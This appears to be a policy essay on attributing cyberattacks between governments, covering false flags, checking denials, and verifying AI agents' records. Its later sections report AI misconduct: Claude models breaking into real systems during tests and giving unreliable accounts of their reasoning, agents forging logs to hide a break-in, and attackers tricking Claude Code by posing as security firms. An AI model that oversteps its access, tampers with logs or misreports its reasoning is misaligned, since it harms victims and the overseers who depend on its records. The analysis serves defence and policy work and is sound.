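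After a week, the sender can begin to state its confidence in each judgement separately. The likelihood of a conclusion is easy to confuse with the quality of the evidence for it. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* gave both. British analysts had "high confidence" in their assessment that a Russian military unit was "almost certainly" responsible, and they defined "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95%. Including the number is even more important in a message that crosses languages than in a press release.

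> The server at the address below almost certainly (95% or more) controlled the software. One group likely rented the server, but we do not know who its members are. We have reached no conclusion about whether a state directed them. The aim appears to have been disruption, not theft. We will tell you if any of these judgements changes, and before we publish a conclusion.

The sender must have a written analysis to support each sentence and be ready to correct any errors, even when that is embarrassing. The promise of advance notice constrains the government most, because ministers may later want to announce sanctions without warning. If they would not honour the promise, the official should leave it out.

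The US government handled SolarWinds in much this way, though more slowly and in public. On 16 December 2020, a joint statement, reproduced in Marañon's *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on the SolarWinds Orion Cyber Incident* (2020), described a significant and ongoing campaign that agencies had discovered over the previous several days. Three weeks later, in CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), the agencies judged that an actor "likely Russian in origin" was behind most or all of the intrusions. They believed at the time that the purpose was to gather intelligence, which was reassuring because spying is less alarming than sabotage. They also said that about 18,000 customers had received the affected product, but that they had so far found further intrusions at fewer than ten government agencies. When the United States formally named the SVR in April, it had nothing to retract, and an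 official described the announcement as an update in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

None of the governments in the table accused a state within a week, and the port's government probably should not either. The April announcement came with sanctions and the expulsion of ten Russian diplomatic staff, according to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). An accused state may reasonably expect punishment, and it will demand proof that the accuser may be unwilling to give. On the day Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, the Russian embassy in London replied that the claim was "not backed by any evidence", as reported in TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

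### The costs of writing early

Early contact prevents surprise if, for instance, the port has to block some of the neighbour's traffic. It also gives honest officials on the other side time to find the server and preserve evidence, and it can keep the incident away from people with an interest in exaggerating it. Huang similarly argues that information should be shared early within and between organisations, without automatically triggering public disclosure or emergency measures.

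But the recipient may be the attacker. If a message lists an address, the attacker learns which part of the operation the victim has found and can infer which parts it has not. The FBI withheld some of its evidence in the Sony case to protect sources and methods, and an official writing in the first hour has much less time than the FBI had to work out what a detail might reveal.

How much a message gives away depends on the incident. An attacker who is wiping a port's computers already knows that the victim has noticed, so reporting the damage reveals almost nothing, and the official should do it at once. The official has a better case for delay when an intruder is quietly copying files and does not know the victim has noticed, because a message would end the victim's chance to watch what the intruder does next. In either case, the first message can include an address the attacker would expect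 the victim to find, and leave out how the victim found anything else.

A wrong message also makes the next one less believable. *Intelligence officials blame Russia for major hack that targeted U.S. government* (Sebenius, 2021) reported that Trump suggested China might be responsible for the SolarWinds hack, and that his own agencies then pointed to Russia. A foreign government that received both claims would have had to guess which one represented American policy. This risk comes from naming a culprit early and hardly applies to a report of effects. If the port later finds that the erasing began at 13:50 and not 14:10, it can send a correction without losing much credibility.

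The European Union followed this approach when hackers attacked Ukrainian government websites in January 2022, during Russia's military build-up. On 14 January, the European Union (2022) condemned the attack, warned that it could contribute to further escalation and offered technical assistance. Britain attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence almost four months later, in an announcement that also covered the Viasat attack.

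### What AI hides and what it records

Investigators have long recognised attackers partly by their habits. The FBI linked the Sony attack to North Korea through similarities in lines of code, encryption and methods of deleting data, and through internet addresses written into the malware. If many attackers use the same few AI models to write their code and messages, investigators will have fewer personal habits to recognise. Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?* (2026) makes this point about text, noting that a threat written through a language model may lack the stylistic markers that identify its author.

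Attackers' behaviour may also become less distinctive. *Can AI-generated adversaries break TTP-based attribution?* (2026) tested AI agents told to imitate five known hacking groups, including the Russian group APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus, on practice networks. ("TTP" stands for tactics, techniques and procedures, an attacker's usual way of working.) The agents copied the groups closely enough to make attribution from behaviour alone significantly harder. However, investigators seldom rely on behaviour alone, and copying Lazarus's methods does not give an agent access to Lazarus's servers.

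*The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025) estimates that tracing one year of American AI output back to the models that produced it would take 200 years of continuous supercomputing, and that the number of possibilities doubles about every six months. But an investigator has to trace only the material from one incident, and would usually care much more about who used the model than which model it was. There is also evidence that the use of AI leaves its own patterns. The security firm Arctic Wolf found that attackers' use of AI clustered by language, way of working and malware family, with clues such as file names and leftover citations from AI web searches.

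More importantly, when an attacker uses a commercial AI service, the developer may now have a record of the attack, because it can log the instructions and the model's actions. The best-known example appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, an American AI developer, detected suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, attributing the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

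The attackers aimed at roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They got the AI to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this a day later.) The AI also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

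A victim's own records would have shown the stream of requests but not the person approving them. Within days, the developer's logs could show whether someone told an agent to attack the port or gave it an ordinary task that went wrong, and so which of the two the neighbour should look for. For the official at the port, this may be the most valuable thing a developer can provide. The logs might also be the only distinctive evidence, because the attackers in Anthropic's case relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools and left little custom malware to compare with earlier attacks.

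In Lin's terms, identifying an account is still closer to identifying a machine than to identifying the state responsible, because the user may have registered under a false name or stolen someone else's login. Anthropic's report does not give the evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state, whereas the FBI gave at least three technical reasons for blaming North Korea in 2014. Anthropic may have good grounds, but another government could not check them from what Anthropic published. The report and its summary mention contact with victims and authorities but do not describe any approach to Beijing or response from it. If Washington wanted to raise such a case through a crisis channel, it would have to decide whether to adopt a company's judgement as its own. In the first days it would do better to pass on the account details and ask what the other side knows.

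Anthropic can also see only the use of its own models. Egan and Nie argue that it caught this campaign because the attackers chose a platform with a team watching for abuse, and that most AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. Attackers can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no developer logs their use. The leading open-weight models come largely from China, so the US government cannot count on their developers for help. More broadly, Egan and Nie argue that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

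An attacker's apparent skill is an unreliable substitute for that evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a year of cases in which attackers used AI, and found patterns that challenge the habit of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. Even without AI, teenagers carried out the attacks that Hamre called "organised and systematic".

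Egan and Nie propose an independent review board with the power to compel evidence from companies. It would investigate attacks afterwards and publish what role AI had played, replacing a weaker cyber review board that the Trump administration dissolved in early 2025. Its findings could teach investigators what to look for, but they would come far too late for the messages sent in the first week. The sample messages therefore describe "software" and ask about AI only conditionally.

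## Allowing for a false flag

The neighbour's server may appear in the port's records because someone wanted the port's government to find it there. A false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's work, is hard for a crisis channel to handle. One call might prevent a dispute between the governments if the neighbour can show that an outsider was using the server. But if the neighbour can only deny involvement, and the port's officials expect it to lie, the call may strengthen their mistaken belief that it was responsible.

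Three past deceptions give some idea of which outcome is more likely. There is no record of the victim in any of them calling the apparent culprit, so the claims below about what a call would have achieved are inferences.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Talos, a threat research group at the American company Cisco, the Games' website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost their wifi. Researchers soon found clues that pointed to North Korea's Lazarus group and to two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT10.

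Many of these clues were easy to fake. When the malware erased a large file, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes, as a Lazarus tool had done, but a published report had already described that routine. The malware also shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool that APT3 used, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download.

One clue, called a Rich header, looked much stronger. Microsoft's standard programming tools add this hidden list to the Windows programs they build, recording which tools were used and how many components each produced. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security firm Kaspersky, reports that on 13 February its analysts found exactly the same header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component and in an earlier Lazarus file, which suggested that the same people had built both.

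The analysts then compared the header with the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft development kit, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist when version 6 came out. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 kit, its header looked completely different. Somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file. The analysts also found another copy of the eraser with a genuine header, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer's was "123".

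Kaspersky published this on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. It wrote on Securelist that the match had seemed suspicious from the start, but acknowledged in a separate account that its researchers had first tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible. In 2020 Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack. The planted evidence had also made real leads harder to trust. Talos noticed several similarities to NotPetya, which Britain also attributes to the Russian military, but thought the attackers had probably left one related piece of unused code as a trap.

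If South Korea had called North Korea on 14 February, North Korea would have denied responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Few people would have believed the denial, because the United States had blamed North Korea for WannaCry only two months earlier. North Korea also had no obvious way to prove that its hackers had not written a file. An accusation could have damaged relations while North Korean athletes were South Korea's guests. A neutral question might have kept the two governments talking while analysts finished their work, but the evidence that cleared Lazarus was in the malware. Other analysts could repeat Kaspersky's comparison. This mattered because people might not have trusted a Russian firm's word in a case where Russia was a suspect.

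### TV5Monde

The deception at the French broadcaster TV5Monde was cruder and lasted longer. On 8 April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate interrupted its broadcasts and took over its social media accounts. According to SecurityWeek, they posted threats and what they said were the identity cards and CVs of relatives of French soldiers fighting Islamic State. The station took 18 hours to resume full operations. French authorities called the attack a likely "terrorist act".

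Two months later, a spokeswoman for the Paris prosecutor said investigators were "focusing on the Russian angle" (The Washington Times, 2015). Russia denied involvement. IBTimes UK's *Russian Hackers blamed for TV5 Monde cyberattack* describes part of the evidence. The security firm FireEye found that the CyberCaliphate's website was on the same block of internet addresses as servers belonging to the Russian group APT28. The site also used a name server and a domain registrar that APT28 had used before.

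This evidence was suggestive, but somebody who wanted to frame APT28 could have rented services from the same companies. *The Social Media Monthly*'s *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* lists three explanations that the security firm Trend Micro still considered possible. APT28 and some Islamist hackers might have broken in separately, APT28 might have passed information to Islamists, or APT28 might have done everything and posed as Islamic State. Trend Micro found the second highly unlikely and thought such a public attack would be extremely out of character for APT28. Britain blamed Russia in October 2018. According to Hackread's *From TV5Monde to Govt*, France formally attributed APT28's attacks to Russian military intelligence in 2025, ten years after the broadcasts went down.

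A hotline would have been almost useless in April 2015, because Islamic State had no crisis contact for France to call. Even if French officials had found someone to ask, Islamic State might have claimed an attack it had not carried out. France had little reason to call Moscow before anyone suspected Russia. The companies that hosted and registered the CyberCaliphate's website were the practical contacts, because their records could have led investigators to APT28 sooner.

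### Turla's Iranian tools

In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US National Security Agency disclosed that Turla, a hacking group suspected of being based in Russia, had been spying through an Iranian group's tools and servers. Because these really were Iranian, Turla did not need to forge evidence pointing to Iran. According to NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), Turla broke into the Iranian group's systems and copied files, lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build the group's tools. It then used the tools on its own targets, mainly in the Middle East. The Iranian group was "almost certainly not aware" that Turla was using its tools.

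A victim who traced such a break-in would have had good reason to blame Iran. Investigators learned otherwise by comparing many victims. On some networks, spyware had been installed from an address linked to Iran, and servers linked to Turla had later connected to it. A log file recovered from one victim showed Turla scanning more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors. The group that installed them would have had little need to search for them. (SC Media reported that Turla had broken into organisations in more than 35 countries, but the advisory says only that it scanned addresses in at least 35.) The NCSC first described Turla's use of the tools in November 2017, but did not announce that they were very likely Iranian until almost two years later.

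Whether this was a false flag is debatable. The NCSC presents the operation as a way to reach more victims, and the misleading trail may have been only a useful side effect. But a victim would have faced the same problem either way.

A call to Tehran could easily have misled the victim. Iranian officials could have truthfully denied the break-in, but the victim, seeing Iranian tools, would probably have concluded that the officials were lying. In some cases an Iranian group had broken into the same network first, so an honest answer would have meant admitting to espionage. Telling Tehran that Turla was inside its hackers' servers would also have helped those hackers secure them, which London and Washington had little reason to want while they were still investigating.

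### Who gains when rivals expect the worst

An outsider who frames one state for an attack on another can hurt both without fighting either. This is easier when the two states distrust each other, because a government that already suspects its rival needs less evidence to believe the rival is responsible. Nobody has measured the effect, but a made-up example shows how it could work.

Suppose investigators find a clue that would appear in 90% of attacks by the suspected state and 15% of attacks by anyone else. The clue is six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so by Bayes' rule:

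odds of guilt after finding the clue = odds before × 6

A government that initially put the chance of guilt at 5% would now put it at 24%, while one that started at 50% would now put it at 86%. If retaliating against an innocent state is four times as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, retaliation makes sense only when the chance of guilt is above 80%. The same clue would therefore lead only the more suspicious government to retaliate.

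If outsiders had good reason to plant the clue, it might appear in 45% of their attacks instead of 15%. Finding it would then only double the odds that the rival was responsible, leaving the suspicious government 67% sure, which is below its threshold. A government that has a well-known quarrel with another should therefore give less weight to easily forged clues against that rival, although it will probably be inclined to give them more.

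Distrust also weakens the channel. If the suspect would deny responsibility whether guilty or innocent, its denial is no evidence either way. Two friendly governments could compare server records and look for the outsider together, but rivals may fear revealing too much.

The United States and China seem like good targets for a false flag. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) describes prominent Americans attributing domestic campaigns against AI to Chinese manipulation. Elon Musk called a former Anthropic employee's resignation post a psy-op (psychological operation), and President Trump said that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Siegel does not judge whether such claims are true. But people who suspect a Chinese plot behind a local planning dispute may need little evidence to blame China for a cyberattack.

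Someone trying to frame a rival could also take over its AI system. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson argues for human control partly because someone could compromise an autonomous system, leaving the target of the resulting attack unable to tell whether a government ordered it. This would resemble Turla's operation, with the outsider using a real Chinese or American system.

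### A procedure for the official

The official at the port can begin by listing who would benefit from the attack and who would benefit from the blame. The list should include criminals who want a distraction and states that dislike both governments. The official should use it only to add suspects, never to rule them out, because motives are easy to miss. When the French investigation turned to Russia, TV5Monde's chief executive said he did not have "the slightest idea" why Russia would attack the station. CFR's *Compromise of TV5 Monde* still describes the reason for the disguise as unknown.

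The technical staff can then rank the clues by how easy they are to forge. The table gives a rough order, from easiest to hardest.

| Clue | What a forger would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of responsibility | A website or a hijacked account | The CyberCaliphate |
| Published code or free tools | A download | Olympic Destroyer's erasing routine |
| The companies that host or register a site | An account with the same companies | The CyberCaliphate's website |
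| A group's way of working | Careful study, or an AI agent that can imitate it | AI imitations of known groups |
| A hidden build record | Specialist knowledge and a program that fits the record | Olympic Destroyer's header |
| A group's private keys and control servers | A break-in at the group itself | Turla |
| Information from inside the attacker's organisation | A way to deceive an intelligence service's own sources | None of these three cases |

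The staff should use the same ranking for clues that clear a suspect. Ten clues from the top of the table may all come from one forger, so adding them up can create false confidence. Talos points out that the most reliable information is also the hardest to share.

Next, the official can ask the neighbour a question that an innocent government would want to answer and a guilty one would want to avoid. "Did you do this?" fails because both would say no. The official might write:

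> The server at the address below sent the erasing software to our port between 14:05 and 16:30 UTC on Tuesday. Someone outside your country may have been controlling it. Please send us its connection records for that afternoon, or have your CERT and ours examine a copy of the server together. If someone is trying to cause trouble between our governments, we would both benefit from knowing who it is.

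If the neighbour is innocent, the records may identify whoever framed it, while a guilty neighbour has to refuse, stall or invent records, which the port can then compare with its own. A good answer is strong evidence, but refusal and silence are weak evidence. The port's question would have worked badly on Iran in the Turla case, because Iran was innocent of one operation and guilty of another.

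Meanwhile, ministers should delay any action they could not undo if the neighbour turned out to be innocent. The port can unblock an address later, but it cannot restore evidence on a foreign server that the government's cyber forces have wiped, and withdrawing an accusation or a sanction does not repair all the damage. For each delay, the official should set an end date or specify the evidence that would end it. Otherwise a guilty neighbour could keep the port waiting indefinitely by raising the possibility of a false flag.

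### Imitations and invented incidents

AI can help a forger with technical details as well as with imitating a group's behaviour. Olympic Destroyer's forgery failed because the header did not fit the program and the attackers forgot to add it to one copy. An AI system could check for such mistakes before each attack. Investigators could use similar systems to look for mismatches, so it is not obvious whether forgers or investigators will gain more.

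Server records are becoming less trustworthy too. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to hide it, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (2026). The agents didn't frame anyone, but an attacker who can remove its own traces from a log may also be able to add someone else's.

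AI can also produce a convincing report of an attack that never took place. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, by two advisers at the consulting firm FTI, describes a case in which a language model invented a data breach at a company, including specific technical details. A reporter at a reputable outlet picked up the story, and the company began a crisis response. In another case, a cybersecurity publication attributed AI-generated quotes to a real researcher in a story about a fraud costing nearly a billion pounds. The advisers work in crisis communications, so they have a stake in the problem. They withheld the companies' names, but CyberScoop confirmed that the incidents happened. They warn that false stories can enter the automated feeds that security teams use to spot threats, and that some systems may respond by cutting connections.

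Some people invent incidents. OpenAI found a network of probably fake accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Unlike OpenAI, a foreign government reading the posts could not check OpenAI's systems to see whether the claim was true.

Government analysts can make the same kind of mistake with secret information. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapon components. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese state media article that retells a CNN investigation, reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with intercepted intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer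 review found the error. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) also covers CNN's report. Nobody had tried to frame China, and finding the mistake did not require a call to Beijing. Before using a channel to ask about an attack, an official should make sure someone has examined an affected computer or the original intelligence.

Washington and Beijing may have discussed false flags when they considered an AI channel in the spring of 2026. TechLetters' *Agentic AI is just IT, but messier*, a newsletter from May, cites a Wall Street Journal report and lists misattribution as one of four subjects for the channel, describing a third party using an AI model to fake a state's operation. However, The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists only three subjects from the same newspaper's reporting: unexpected model behaviour, autonomous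 weapons and attacks by non-state groups. The September agreement is vaguer. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the American summary promises a channel for incidents involving "SI", the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, while the Chinese one refers to jointly preventing AI's "misuse and abuse". Neither phrase commits the two governments to help each other investigate a suspected false flag.

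### How often false flags succeed

Sceptics can reasonably argue that false flags are too rare to deserve this much attention. Few are well documented, investigators exposed the ones described here, and none of those is known to have escalated a conflict. A good forgery is difficult to make because every detail has to fit. Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer* describes how the mixture of Chinese and North Korean code quickly made its lead analyst suspect a deception. Intelligence services can also draw on spies and intercepted messages, which a forged file does not affect.

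Being too suspicious also has drawbacks. Talos warned that a guilty country could support its denial by citing researchers who had wrongly blamed someone else. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A government that saw a false flag behind every clue would add to that difficulty.

The record is less reassuring than it looks, though, because an unexposed false flag would appear in it as an ordinary attack by the wrong country. After Olympic Destroyer, Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to The Japan Times (2018). He was exaggerating, since his colleagues had just exposed the forgery, but he also expected the security industry to make many mistakes. A false flag also may not need to deceive experts. The Cipher Brief suggests that the aim can be to make the public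 doubt an attribution, so that leaders have less support for responding.

The sceptics' biggest problem is time, because a forgery only has to last until the victim makes the decision it was meant to influence. Public exposure took 27 days for Olympic Destroyer, about two months for TV5Monde and almost two years for Turla. Such delays are tolerable when a government can wait weeks before retaliating, but not in a military standoff where leaders believe they must decide the same day. Kaspersky's analysts had doubts about the Lazarus header long before they could publish proof that it was fake. In a short crisis, officials may have only such doubts to go on, and an automated system that strikes back at the apparent source would not take them into account.

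## Checking a denial or an assurance

Suppose the neighbour denies that its government attacked the port, and promises to stop any attack that comes from its territory. The promise is an assurance, a commitment about conduct. The port's official has to decide how far to believe each statement.

A state can prove that it carried out an attack more easily than that it did not. If the neighbour's intelligence service wanted to take credit for wiping the port's computers, it could sign a message with the private key that controlled the malware. To prove its innocence, the neighbour's government would have to account for every agency, contractor and rented server it might have used, and the port could still suspect it of leaving one out.

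Some lawyers have argued that a state should have to prove its innocence when an attack comes from its infrastructure, since it has the best access to the facts. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, conclude that current law does not require this. The group's European members think, though, that a state must at least stop an ongoing unlawful operation that comes from or passes through its networks.

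Narrow denials are easier to check than broad ones. "We have not attacked you" covers everything a government does, while "only the shipping company that rents this server logged in on Tuesday afternoon" covers one machine and a few hours. The port asked earlier about one server on one afternoon, which invites a narrow denial.

### How much a reply should change the port's mind

If the port's analysts put the chance that the neighbour's government is responsible at 60%, the odds of guilt are 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule applies to a reply as it did to the planted clue:

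odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if guilty ÷ chance of this reply if innocent)

A bare denial leaves suspicion at 60%, because guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to issue one. Suppose the neighbour also hands over server logs, which an innocent government could supply 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake 20% of the time. The odds of guilt then fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, a suspicion of about 27%. The table adds some variations.

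| What the port receives | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Logs | 20% | 80% | 27% |
| Logs, if faking them has become easy | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| Logs, plus equally good records from an independent source | 4% | 64% | 9% |
| No logs, from a government that shares them whenever it can | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| No logs, from a government that usually keeps them secret | 80% | 70% | 63% |

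The last two rows show why a refusal is hard to interpret. A refusal is strong evidence of guilt only if an innocent government would have shared its logs, and many would not. The fourth row applies only if the second source is independent. Another log from the same ministry adds little, because anyone who forged the first could have forged the second too.

All these percentages are guesses, but making them forces the analysts to ask how easily a guilty government could have sent the same reply.

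### What the two governments can exchange

Server logs can show who connected to the attacking machine and when. The port's equipment recorded the traffic that arrived, so any forged entries would have to match that record. But the most important entry, the login by whoever controlled the server, may exist only on the neighbour's side. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) notes that tamper-evident logs can prove that nobody altered the entries, but not that the log is complete. Logs can also expose other customers' activity or the layout of a government network. To limit this, the neighbour could send only the entries for the relevant afternoon, but that would make it easier to leave something out.

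The port can examine a malware sample without trusting whoever supplied it. If the neighbour's CERT recovered the sample from damaged computers in its own country, the neighbour may be a victim too, although a guilty state could infect a few of its own machines. By sending a sample, the neighbour reveals little beyond which computers were infected. The port takes a bigger risk if it sends one, because it could give an innocent neighbour a working weapon or show a guilty one what the port has captured.

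Seizing a named server stops attacks from that machine and shows that the neighbour is willing to act. It doesn't prove the neighbour's innocence, because an intelligence service could give up a rented server it no longer needs. The seizure is more useful if the neighbour copies the disk within hours and sends the port the copy's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Handing over the copy itself could reveal other customers' files.

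Joint forensic work is harder to fake, because the port's analysts can choose where on the disk to look. It also carries the most risk for both sides, because the port's questions reveal what it has already found and the disk may contain traces of unrelated spying. Both governments would need to send people who can do the work. At an American–Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes regular talks that would include reviews after incidents, where analysts could meet.

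A neutral third party, such as another country's CERT, could examine both governments' evidence and tell them only its conclusion. The governments would not have to show each other their secrets, but they would have to trust the examiner with them.

The port could also break into the server and take the evidence. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a state may use evidence it obtained illegally. The European members think it may, though it remains responsible for the break-in. The Chinese members think such evidence should not support a public accusation, so it might do little to persuade Beijing.

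### When the attacks stop after a promise

A government can check an assurance without revealing secrets by watching whether attacks stop, but the result can be hard to interpret, as the best-known example shows. In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise. FireEye had found a 90% fall in break-ins by China-based groups over two years.

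FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the promise much less credit. The firm followed 72 groups from early 2013 and counted 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it to reforms of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. According to MIT Technology Review, one theory among former officials and security experts was that purely commercial spying had never been a priority for China's central government, which would mean the government gave up little by making the promise.

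Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. This did not prove that China had broken its promise, because the promise did not cover military spying and some of the files the groups looked for, such as those on navigation technology, had both military and commercial uses. FireEye could also see only part of the activity, so a group that had become stealthier might have looked like one that had stopped.

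The port needs a record of how often attacks came before the promise, and a way to detect quieter ones. If the software has already wiped everything it could reach, the fact that it has stopped isn't evidence that the promise was kept.

A sudden stop can also weaken the neighbour's earlier denial. If the attacks end an hour after the neighbour promises to stop them, someone there could evidently reach whoever or whatever was responsible. This makes the neighbour's next promise more believable, but the neighbour should explain how it ended the attacks if it wants the port to believe it did not start them.

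### Why inspectors cannot count code

Arms control is a possible model, since rivals have long let inspectors check their promises. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft has suggested copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty through inspections.

Inspectors can count missiles because each one is a large object that can be in only one place. Attack code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are files. A government can delete one in front of an inspector and keep a copy on a memory card. Inspecting a file can also give it away, because anyone who can read attack code can copy it or tell the maker of the targeted software which flaw to fix. And the file may not reveal its owner's intentions, because a company could use the same AI agent to test its own defences or to break into a port's computer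 systems.

Inspectors can count the hardware that runs large AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check how others use it:

- security features in AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
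- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other three methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much depends on whether the people involved stay loyal or lie well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology.

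The inspections that Baker and colleagues consider could support a treaty on training powerful models, but they would not show who used a model against the port on Tuesday. They involve thousands of chips running for months, whereas an agent that spends an afternoon in one network may need only a few chips.

### Records of what an AI agent did

For a single incident, the agent's own records are more useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, and that whoever deploys the agent protect those logs from tampering. But according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), agents typically write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

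Sardianos and colleagues propose a design called HANSARD, which would use separate recorders that the agents could not control. The recorders would sign and number an entry each time an agent called the model, used a tool, sent another agent a message, wrote to memory or delegated a task. A missing number would expose a deletion. A company using the design would also declare in advance what it would record, so an investigator could tell records that had disappeared from ones that were never made. The design cannot detect activity that bypasses the recorders, and a company that controls them could still invent entries. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want investigators to compare records from several organisations.

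With several agents, a company can make a true but misleading denial. Suppose agents from three companies were in the port's network and any one of them would have erased the files. Each company can correctly say that the port would have lost its files anyway. Sardianos and colleagues propose replaying the incident from the records, removing the agents one at a time and then all together, and calculating:

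ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

Here v is the probability that removing those agents would have prevented the damage. In the example, v is 0 for each agent alone and 1 for all three together, so ρ is 1, which means the agents jointly caused the harm although no single one was decisive. The calculation does not settle who should pay, and it needs records detailed enough to replay.

Other researchers are developing ways to check records against the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system in which one server logs every input and output and another re-runs a random sample. If 1% of the records were false and re-running always exposed a false one, checking 300 would give a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. But a sample of that size would probably miss a single false record among a million, and it could not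 include records that had been deleted.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. The verifier follows randomly chosen paths through the model's calculations and compares each step with the genuine weights, which should expose a company that has secretly used a different model. Both methods test whether an output came from a particular model, but neither identifies who used the model. The verifier also needs access to the weights, which few developers would give a foreign government.

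A developer can sometimes identify the account, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shares intelligence about misuse with authorities where appropriate. But Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) describes a service that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. For a customer of that service, the developer might be able to confirm that its monitor raised no alarm but have no transcript to show the port.

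Even a cooperative developer with full records can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set that also involved internet access. In August, while preparing material for the AI evaluator METR, the company found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

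Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had suggested that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it had relied too heavily on their own accounts. A government that had passed on the July explanation as an assurance would have had to correct it.

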